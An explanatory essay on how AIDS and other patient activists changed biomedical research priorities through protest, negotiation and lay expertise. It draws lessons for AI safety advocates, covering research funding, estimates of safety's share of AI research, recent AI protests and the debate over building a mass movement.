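# How patient and activist movements changed biomedical research priorities, and what AI safety advocates can learn from them

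## Who decides what gets researched in medicine and in AI

In patient activism, people with a disease and their families and friends organise to influence which biomedical questions scientists study, how they test treatments and who takes part in those decisions. Charities had long raised money for research, but in the 1980s patients also began to argue with scientists and regulators about the research itself, and sometimes they won. AI safety advocates want more research into making AI systems behave as intended, measuring whether they do, and preventing serious harm from them. Like patient activists, they are trying to influence research when other people control the budgets, laboratories and rules.

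The AIDS movement set the pattern for patient activism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the first official report on the disease in June 1981. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* (Padamsee, 2018) recounts how gay community groups ran support services and prevention programmes while the federal response stalled. In March 1987 New Yorkers founded a protest group, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), and in the early 1990s its treatment specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Breast cancer advocates created the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991. Families living with rare diseases had set up the National Organization for Rare Disorders in 1983, when many of these diseases were too uncommon to interest drug companies.

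Activism over AI is more recent than patient activism. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) begins his account in 2013, when opponents of autonomous weapons launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. More than 8,000 people signed a 2015 open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and the protest group PauseAI formed in 2023.

### How medicine sets its priorities

No single body decides what American medicine studies. In 2023 US drug companies spent $96 billion on research and development, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, had a budget of $47.7 billion, according to *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025).

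*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes how the NIH gets its public money. The NIH director works out a preliminary budget with the heads of the agency's 27 institutes and centres, NIH consults its parent department and the White House budget office, and the president's request goes to Congress. Congress then appropriates the money by passing a law that gives each institute a sum for the year, sometimes with instructions attached. Most institutes cover a disease, an organ or a stage of life. They publish calls for research on topics they think are neglected, and they also keep money for ideas that scientists bring to them.

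Most NIH money goes to universities and hospitals as grants, and other scientists choose among the applicants. Researchers submit proposals for peer review, in which a panel of specialists from outside NIH, called a study section, scores each one from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The institute's advisory council, which includes some members of the public, gives a second opinion, and the institute's director makes the final decision. Members of Congress can therefore add money for breast cancer research without having a vote on which proposals receive it, and study sections have no power to move money between institutes.

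The totals shift slowly; Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's NIH funding in 2008 was the best predictor of its funding in 2019. They suggest that perhaps the most important reason is that officials and academic researchers have built up expertise in particular diseases and may argue for keeping the money there. A new movement therefore has to contend with people who depend on the existing budget, many of whom also sit on the panels.

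From 2000 to 2019, companies ran more clinical trials for diseases on which patients and insurers spent more for treatment, while NIH funding hardly responded to that spending. Cabral and colleagues found this by comparing 96 diseases. They used the number of company-sponsored trials as a stand-in for research spending, which firms do not disclose by disease. A change in public priorities can still reach company laboratories some years later, because 41% of private clinical projects build on work that NIH supported, according to an estimate that Cabral and colleagues cite.

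The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The company must give the agency its laboratory and animal data before it tests the drug in people. Testing usually has three phases. The first checks safety and dosage in a few dozen volunteers, the second involves a few hundred patients, and the third uses a group large enough to settle whether the drug works. Since 1962, US law has required evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. FDA staff examine the company's data and may consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice the agency can reject. Companies design their trials to satisfy the FDA, so its rules on evidence shape research long before a company applies for approval.

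The FDA most often wants a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo or the existing treatment. If doctors picked who got the drug, they might pick the healthier patients. With random assignment, the two groups should differ only by luck and by the drug. Suppose that 1,000 people with HIV join a trial, 500 in each group, and after two years 100 people in the comparison group (20%) and 70 in the drug group (14%) have died. If the drug did nothing, luck alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than two trials in a hundred.

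Two years is a long time for a dying person to wait for a trial's result. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. For HIV, the obvious candidate was the count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. Say that four months into the same trial, the count averages 380 in the drug group and 300 in the comparison group. The researchers have a result twenty months sooner, but they don't yet know whether anyone will live longer. A drug could raise the count by 80 and still leave 100 people dead in each group, because it poisons some patients or because the extra cells protect nobody. How far to trust surrogates became one of the central disputes of AIDS activism, especially once FDA began to grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate while it must still run trials to confirm the benefit.

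### How AI research gets its direction

In AI, the companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier labs, decide what to study, pay for it, run the experiments and sell the product. In medicine, separate institutions share these roles. No US statute requires frontier labs to prove to an agency that a new model works and is safe before they sell it, as drug companies must do for a new drug.

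AI companies have far larger research budgets than anyone else in the field. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures reported by the *Financial Times* and summarised in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). TechSpot put the company's research spending a year earlier at $7.81 billion. The 2025 research figure equals about two-fifths of the whole NIH budget for 2023. US civilian agencies requested about $3 billion for AI research in 2025, which has to fund much of the work done at universities.

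The labs spend much of their money on computing power. *The finances of AI*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it would spend almost $40 billion a year, though some of that pays for serving customers. A university can rent the same kinds of chips but cannot afford them on this scale.

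How a lab uses its research compute matters as much as how much it has. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. The people who allocate that compute within the company do roughly the job that institute directors and study sections do at NIH, except that the applicants and judges all work for the same employer.

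Staff also have some say. Belfield argues that skilled AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because they are scarce, and quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power". In the best-known case, in 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and two months later the company announced that it would not renew the contract. This bargaining power may not last, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them. Labs increasingly use AI to build the next AI, a trend that Anthropic now tracks, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

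Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside the labs, but that money is partly tied to the labs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among its sources, and suspects that two other large donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily invested in AI. A crash in AI company valuations could therefore reduce funding for both the labs and their outside critics.

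Outsiders also have far less information about AI research spending than patient groups have about medical research spending. NIH reports its yearly spending across 285 research areas and diseases, so an advocate for people with Parkinson's disease can look up the figure and complain about it. Frontier labs don't routinely publish equivalent figures, and they have become more secretive about their models. Stanford HAI (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data volumes of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

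### How much AI research is safety research

The nearest thing to a spending figure covers one company for one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. Safety work accounted for about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure leaves out salaries and depends on what Anthropic counted as safety. It is also a poor guide to the industry average, because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. However, somebody could check the figure. Wheatley notes that Anthropic describes compute as among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

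The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify AI safety articles in a very large collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 of these articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The definition of safety is deliberately broad and includes security and related concerns, but the count excludes articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish.

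ETO's newer data cover 2019 to 2024 and allow a rough update. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Over the same years, researchers published nearly 200,000 articles on the use of AI in medicine, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts at roughly 10% of AI research. On these figures, safety makes up a little under 3% of AI research, less than a third of the share for medical applications.

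At the leading machine-learning conferences, the share of accepted papers on safety is higher, and it rose from about 1% in 2022 to about 8% in 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the count includes many on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and resistance to attack, which not everyone would count as safety research.

None of these paper counts can show what the labs do in private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to estimate safety's share of the labs' research by classifying 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest. But one reply in the discussion of the study pointed out that frontier labs rarely publish work that makes their models more capable.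 If most of the other work stays secret, the published record overstates safety's share, and a fall in that published share may only mean that product teams have started publishing posts too.

Roughly 1,100 people were working full time at AI safety organisations and teams in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures come from a tally of known groups, and the headcounts are partly guesses. The tally misses many academics who study safety outside these groups, and it includes some staff at broader institutes who mostly work on other things. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

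These estimates range from 2% to 8%, mostly because of differences in what was counted. ETO notes that there is no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. Campaigners who ask for "more safety research" would have to specify which estimate they want to raise and who should measure it.

### Four things a movement can change

Funding is the easiest change to see, but it can mislead because it can grow without any change in priorities. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If safety kept a steady 6% of research compute, and research kept its share of the total, spending on safety compute would quadruple every year, and so would spending on making models more powerful.

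The direction of research is what the available money is spent on. Doubling AI safety's share of a fixed research budget would change that direction. So would the shift that ACT UP members pressed for within AIDS research, from new antiviral drugs to the infections that were killing patients in the meantime. A movement can win a larger budget without changing the direction of research, since scientists may spend the new money on what they already wanted to study.

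The standard of evidence determines which results count, and for what. The FDA's choice between accepting a CD4 count and requiring survival data determines how long a trial lasts, how many people it needs, and how certain its conclusions can be. Padamsee credits ACT UP's confrontations with FDA and NIH officials for regulatory changes that cut two or more years from drug approval. AI labs largely choose their own tests and passing scores, so advocates who want a stricter standard often have to start by asking for a common one.

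By around 1990, according to Padamsee, AIDS activists had persuaded federal agencies to admit patient representatives and lay experts to their decision-making bodies. Membership does not bring funding by itself, and a member may lose every vote, but it gives them a say in later decisions about budgets, topics and evidence that protesters cannot anticipate. In AI, the most important decisions are made inside companies, and outsiders take part by invitation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

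## Protest combined with negotiation

AIDS activists were also waiting for invitations in 1988, when David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP New York, could not get a meeting with FDA officials about access to experimental drugs. Sarah Schulman, an ACT UP member who later wrote a history of the group, told Ordower in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization* that Barr and his allies planned a national demonstration at the agency largely to change this. Barr told Schulman that the officials took his call the day after the demonstration.

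ACT UP members first settled on demands specific enough for an official to grant or refuse, then staged protests that made refusal embarrassing and disruptive. When officials agreed to meet, the group sent people who had taught themselves enough about drug trials to argue over the details.

### The FDA, October 1988

ACT UP saw the FDA as the main obstacle between patients and new drugs. To prepare for the demonstration, the New York chapter gave its members a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs and whom the trials left out. Its media committee then reduced the handbook to a few demands for the press, as Epstein (1996) recounts in *Impure Science*. ACT UP wanted patients to be able to get a drug as soon as an early trial had shown it to be safe and there was some theoretical reason to think it worked. It wanted researchers to replace placebo-controlled trials with other designs,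 and to let participants take medicines against opportunistic infections (illnesses that take hold when the immune system fails). It also wanted trials to admit women, people of colour, drug users and people with haemophilia, and insurers to pay for experimental treatment, though the FDA could not order insurers to do so.

Schulman recalled that some of the other chapters wanted to march on the Capitol. The New Yorkers insisted on the FDA's headquarters in suburban Rockville, Maryland, because the decision-makers worked there. To get publicity, they told reporters that the protest would be bigger than a famous Vietnam-era demonstration at the Pentagon, which Schulman calls "a total lie". They also introduced reporters to people with AIDS from their own cities, so that each paper had a local story.

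On 11 October more than a thousand people gathered at the building. Some lay down under cardboard tombstones ("I got the placebo. R.I.P."), others blocked the doors and a road, and police arrested about 200. Barr later said the display "was theater and we knew it was theater". Two weeks later a small group of activists met with FDA officials. For that meeting, they chose about five priorities from roughly forty demands and kept to them.

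The activists' next big success came from NIH. Jim Eigo, a playwright in ACT UP New York, had helped devise a scheme called parallel track, under which patients who could not join a drug trial would get the drug while the trial went on. According to Schulman, he sent it to Anthony Fauci, who directed AIDS research at NIH, got no answer, and eventually shouted at him during a public speech.

Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment information group in San Francisco, argued that researchers should agree for their own sake, because the restrictions were ruining their data. He told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that when patients could get a drug only by joining a trial, they lied or paid bribes to get in, shared pills to dilute the risk of a placebo, and dropped out if they discovered they were on one. Fauci was at that meeting. In June 1989, at an AIDS conference in Montreal,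 he also met privately with Larry Kramer, a founder of ACT UP who had called him "an incompetent idiot" in print. Fauci then publicly endorsed parallel track, saying that it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get patients into trials and that his institute could start the programme without a new law.

Eight months after the Rockville protest, the government's leading AIDS official had accepted much of the demand for early access. The FDA issued its accelerated approval rules in 1992.

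Fauci gives more of the credit to his own decision to listen. In an interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* (Lederman and Greenspan, 2024), he says that scientists and regulators had told the activists "We know what's best for you", and that the activists set out to be disruptive until somebody paid attention. They made him a target. When he "put aside the theatrics", he found that their complaints made sense and invited them in, which he says no government official had done before. He and Schulman agree that the attacks came before the conversation, but they differ over how quickly he listened. She remembers an unanswered proposal and says that the women in ACT UP fought for two years to get a meeting with him. Fauci is recalling an episode from more than thirty years ago that reflects well on him, but he did take a real risk with his colleagues, many of whom thought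 the activists had no business discussing trial design.

### NIH, May 1990

The complaint against NIH was harder to put in a slogan. NIH tested AIDS drugs through the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of researchers at hospitals and universities. By 1990 the network had received more than $250 million. ACT UP's Treatment & Data Committee objected that it had spent most of its effort on AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, and its chemical relatives. Dozens of other compounds were waiting for a first trial in people, and research on opportunistic infections was short of money. The researchers who ran the big trials also sat on the committees that chose which trials to fund, and those committees met in private. ACT UP wanted NIH to open the meetings and give patients' representatives a vote on every committee.

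In late 1989, ACT UP members walked into one of these meetings uninvited. NIH responded by offering an advisory group, the Community Constituency Group, which would meet the researchers four times a year, but ACT UP refused to settle for that. Many researchers thought the activists should not be at the meetings. One asked how anyone could hold a serious scientific discussion alongside somebody who thought an unproven drug was "the greatest thing since sliced bread".

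On 21 May 1990 about a thousand demonstrators came to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, shouting "Ten years, one billion dollars, one drug, big deal." They occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the trials programme, and police arrested 82 of them. John James, who edited a treatment newsletter, noted that the public could easily picture the FDA as a villain withholding drugs but had no way to judge a dispute over scientific priorities. The demonstration therefore had to influence mainly officials who already knew the argument.

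Those officials were still on speaking terms with the organisers. Before the protest, Peter Staley of ACT UP proposed having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it and make clear that the organisers wanted to keep talking. Fauci told the *New York Times* afterwards that he was surprised to hear "irrational" language from people he knew from meetings.

After a year-long campaign, Fauci overruled the researchers. NIH opened all of the network's meetings, and each of the 22 community representatives got a regular seat on one of its committees, including the executive committee that made the final decisions. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric.

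### The quarrel over meeting officials

Success made it harder to hold ACT UP together. By then, the members who negotiated with officials knew far more about drug trials than those who demonstrated outside, and the negotiators had begun to socialise with the people they were fighting. According to Schulman, most demonstrators did not know that there was an inside strategy as well as an outside one. She thinks things might have ended differently if they had.

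The dispute was sharpest over issues affecting women. Drug trials had largely excluded women who might become pregnant, and the official definition of AIDS left out symptoms that only women had, so many sick women could not claim benefits. The men of the Treatment & Data Committee met NIH officials routinely, but Maxine Wolfe of the Women's Caucus said that to get a single meeting, the women had to occupy Hoth's offices, telephone constantly, threaten another sit-in and confront him in front of 5,000 colleagues at a conference.

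They won a national conference on women and HIV, which NIH held in December 1990. As the conference closed, three of the women ran into members of the Treatment & Data Committee in the hotel lobby, who were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

Women in the chapter then proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings with the government. It would have stopped officials from dealing only with the best-connected activists and ignoring everyone else. Mark Harrington, one of the committee's leaders, thought it made no sense to give up access that the movement had just won after years of fighting. Many members had HIV, and six months was a long time for them to wait.

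By early 1992 the core of the committee had left to form TAG, a smaller and more selective group. Barr called ACT UP New York "a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room" and said people could keep that up for only so long. ACT UP San Francisco had already split after a surge of new members in 1990. Some, mostly HIV-positive gay white men, wanted to concentrate on getting drugs to patients, while others also wanted to fight racism, sexism and inequality in American health care.

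TAG's members could now work on research without first winning a vote at a large meeting. They were also less accountable to the wider movement, and Epstein finds that their links with it had weakened by 1992. They kept their access to officials but were less able to bring out a thousand people to support them.

### Other pressures on the officials

Advocates of deregulation, as well as protesters, pushed the FDA towards faster approval. The Heritage Foundation, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page and people in the Reagan White House had wanted to loosen drug regulation for years, and some proposed repealing the 1962 law that required evidence of effectiveness. They argued that the agency was destroying drug companies. In March 1987, the month ACT UP was founded, the FDA announced a plan to let dying patients have unapproved drugs, although activists thought it added little to existing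 practice.

Patients also ignored the law by forming buyers' clubs, which imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply. The FDA was reluctant to raid the clubs, and in July 1988, three months before the Rockville demonstration, its commissioner announced that patients could import small quantities for their own use. He made the announcement in a hall where ACT UP members had filled the first three rows with signs accusing the FDA of killing them.

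George H. W. Bush also succeeded Ronald Reagan as president in January 1989. Padamsee credits ACT UP's confrontations with the faster approvals, but she also describes the Bush administration as less obstructive than Reagan's and finds that the party in the White House shaped AIDS policy more clearly than any other factor.

Some kind of faster approval would probably have come without ACT UP, perhaps later and on terms closer to what the drug companies wanted. The seats on NIH committees are stronger evidence that protest worked, because deregulation played no part in creating them and many of the researchers who had to share their committees opposed them. The women's experience also supports this, since they belonged to the same organisation as the men and approached the same officials, but got meetings only after sit-ins. These are not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that protest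 made the most difference when officials had little other reason to give way.

### Protest against AI companies

AI protests have mostly been much smaller. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful systems and forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI has blockaded OpenAI's offices. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

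Attendance at AI protests grew in 2026, at least in London. About 300 people joined a march there in February, PauseAI's biggest protest until then. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at its rally on 21 November at around 1,000, though Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only hundreds at that weekend's march. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at another group's rally in September.

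A few people have tried to make up for small crowds with personal sacrifice. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because a brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated. He argued that companies respond to people who come every day and are "actually being annoying".

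Others have been arrested or jailed. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old from San Francisco, locked the doors of OpenAI's offices during a protest (International Business Times UK, *'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026) and received a 14-day sentence (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). In August 2026, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

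By the autumn, groups with other priorities had joined in. The organisers' page for a walkout on 20 October, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement as partners. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters that day wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 5 December the environmental group Extinction Rebellion helped lead hundreds of people through London to call for AI rules and an end to the rapid building of data centres.

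A freeze is a clear demand, but it is harder to grant than the ones ACT UP took into its meetings. Fauci could start parallel track on his own authority and order his own researchers to open their committees. No official or executive has comparable power over AI development as a whole, and a company that stopped alone would expect its competitors to carry on. A lab can also refuse more easily than the FDA or NIH could. Those agencies answered to Congress and could not ignore front-page stories about dying constituents for long, whereas a private company can lock its doors and wait for two dozen protesters to leave.

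AI safety already has negotiators in frontier labs, governments and think tanks, and a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support safety measures publicly. But most of these people belong to different organisations from the protesters, and some want nothing to do with them. Few people in AI are in a position, as Staley was, to help plan a demonstration and have dinner with its target in the same week.

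### Threats, violence and the radical flank

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that security staff attributed to a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Early on 10 April 2026, according to federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

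Both protest groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). He had, however, joined PauseAI's public Discord forum about two years earlier. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him, none explicitly calling for violence and one that it had flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that in December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI removed him from the forum after the attack.

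Some prominent people in Silicon Valley still blamed the wider movement, accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence. An open forum cannot vet everyone who posts, and a group that warns of human extinction will attract some people who conclude that anything is justified.

Scholars of social movements call the effect of extreme groups on moderate ones the "radical flank effect". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, told Transformer that a radical group may help everyone working on an issue by drawing attention to it, or may damage the reputation of the whole movement, particularly if people turn to violence.

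Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group declared that it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with drawing far more attention to insulation, which more moderate groups then turned into policy changes. This is only one case, and gas prices were rising sharply at the time, which gave people another reason to think about insulation. Both Insulate Britain's roadblocks and ACT UP's occupations at the FDA and NIH were obstructive but involved no attacks on anyone, so neither supports the idea that threats or firebombs would help.

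### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that AI safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. He expects such a movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to confuse policy debates with unworkable proposals. He also fears that people would associate serious safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, worries similarly about alliances with broader anti-AI groups. He thinks people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the specialists, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

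Leicht's side can point out that insiders, without staging protests, helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the labs also won computing power for their work.

Supporters of a mass movement reply that these gains were easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its law. The AI industry also began spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 a network of campaign groups called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

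Rogers thinks that technical people underestimate the public's ability to follow a complicated issue. She is more concerned about the risk of political polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US shares that concern, and wants to welcome anyone who supports the group's proposals while keeping its message bipartisan. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined parliamentary lobbying with mass support. But the ban came in 1807, twenty years after the campaign's main committee was founded, so the example offers limited encouragement to people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

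ACT UP's history only partly supports Leicht. The slogan "Federal Death Administration" was extremely reductive, but FDA officials still negotiated because the activists who met with them brought a separate, more careful list of demands. Activists also cooperated with conservatives who wanted to dismantle drug regulation. Barr said this worried him and his colleagues, but not enough to make them stop.

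A coalition over AI may be harder to control than the one over AIDS drugs. Activists, conservatives and companies could all want a faster route to those drugs, but people who oppose a data centre may be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else, which would not increase safety research.

### What moves people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a preregistered randomised trial of which AI harms make people willing to act. It assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores rank the harms and are not percentages of people ready to protest. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

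Signing a petition just after reading about a problem is much easier than joining a march or risking arrest, so the trial provides little evidence about who would become a committed activist. It also measured willingness to act on AI in general, not support for more safety research.

The result fits with events outside the laboratory. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre, while PauseAI's largest protest at the time had drawn about 300 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) offers a psychological explanation, citing research that people confronted with their own mortality tend to become defensive and play down the information. ACT UP built its whole campaign around death, but most of its members did not need to imagine the danger because they were watching their friends die.

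Advocates may not have to choose between messages about catastrophe and messages about immediate harms. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain found that reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Advocates may not even need to persuade people about catastrophe. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that respondents supported six specific policies, including government safety tests and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Such proposals resemble the demands ACT UP took into meetings more than a freeze does, and a legislator could vote for one without accepting any forecast about extinction.

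In the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, data centres were also becoming an issue for candidates. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against planned data centres, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise, and a Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. AI companies were funding campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group Public First Action to help counter the campaign fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

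## How people without credentials became credible to scientists

Few of the activists who negotiated with Fauci had any scientific training. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard, worked as a waiter in a coffee house, and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP. Within a few years he was debating virology with the people who ran the government's drug trials, and some of them had come to value his advice.

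Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, traced how activists like Harrington gained credibility with scientists. They learned the language of medical research, spoke for the patients researchers needed, tied moral arguments to methodological ones, and took sides in existing scientific disputes. Their lay expertise was technical competence gained without formal credentials, which people with credentials came to recognise.

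### Learning the language

Harrington stayed up one night listing the words he would need to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which ACT UP distributed to its members. When Brenda Lein first attended a treatment committee meeting in San Francisco, a colleague handed her a foot-high stack of papers about one protein that stimulates white blood cells. She read the stack about ten times before it made sense. She concluded that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing.

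The activists often learned in the opposite order from medical students. They began with the protocol, or written plan, of a trial that patients had been asked to join. Then they worked back to how the drug was supposed to act, what scientists knew about the virus, and which committees and companies controlled the testing. Their education was narrow, but it covered what a trial committee discusses.

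Researchers noticed the improvement. Douglas Richman, a virologist in the government's trials network, said he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture to the group, but he later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Lein, who wore a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers expected her to know nothing but often took her concerns seriously, if reluctantly, once she started talking about the science. Epstein thinks the researchers' professional norms compelled them to consider a competent argument on its merits.

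The activists also had advantages that many patients lack. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men. Gay communities in the big cities already had newspapers and political organisations, and their members included doctors and scientists who could teach the others. Many people with HIV stayed outwardly healthy for years, so they had time to study as well as a strong reason to do it.

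### Speaking for trial participants

A drug trial needs enough eligible people to volunteer, take what the researchers assign them and stay until the end. Researchers cannot force anyone to do this, and participants who secretly break the rules can ruin the result.

In the imaginary trial of 1,000 people described earlier, 20% of the comparison group died, against 14% of those on the drug. If one in three people in the comparison group secretly took the drug and got its full benefit, that group's death rate would fall to 18%, and the gap would shrink from six percentage points to four. The researchers would then need more than twice as many participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

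It is hard to tell how much cheating took place. Paul Volberding, who led a large trial of AZT, said blood tests had found very little drug sharing among his participants. But researchers knew patients were talking to each other, and a trial that patients disliked might never enroll enough people.

This gave force to the activists' claim that they spoke for patients. They could tell researchers which trial designs patients would refuse, and they could explain a trial to people who were thinking of joining. Epstein borrows a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour and calls them an "obligatory passage point", meaning that researchers needed their cooperation to get the trials done. The activists needed the researchers too, because they wanted the trials to show which drugs worked.

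Activists, people with HIV and trial participants were overlapping but distinct groups, and the activists were often more radical than the people they spoke for. Donald Abrams, a gay AIDS researcher, asked what right activists had to represent a community he also belonged to. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, admitted, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Researchers dealt with them anyway because the activists had convinced officials that they could both speak for patients and fill a street with demonstrators.

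### Making fairness a question of method

In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the government's trials. The trials also included few women, drug users or people with haemophilia. Activists argued that this was unfair, because a trial might be a patient's only way to get a promising drug. This was a fairly new idea in research ethics, which had mostly focused on protecting people from experiments.

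Activists also argued, with support from some biostatisticians, that restricting trials to a uniform group of participants was bad science. A trial conducted mainly on middle-class white men provides weaker evidence about how a drug will work in the other people who will take it. Officials unmoved by the moral argument still had to answer this statistical one. Researchers who preferred uniform groups because they gave cleaner results had to defend that choice against both arguments.

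This worked because fairness and good scientific method led to the same demand, which they don't always do. For example, a patient may be best served by getting a new drug immediately, while the trial needs some patients to go without it.

### Joining an existing dispute

In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, described two competing views of what a trial is for. "Fastidious" researchers want a clean answer, so they recruit similar patients and exclude anything that might confuse the result. "Pragmatic" researchers want an answer that doctors can use, so they accept the variety and mess of ordinary practice. If most people with AIDS take several medicines at once, a fastidious researcher would exclude them from a trial, while a pragmatic one would enrol them.

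Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral eye infection and wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The researchers turned him away because he had already tried another drug. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he told a gay newspaper shortly before his death. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to stay eligible for a better trial later.

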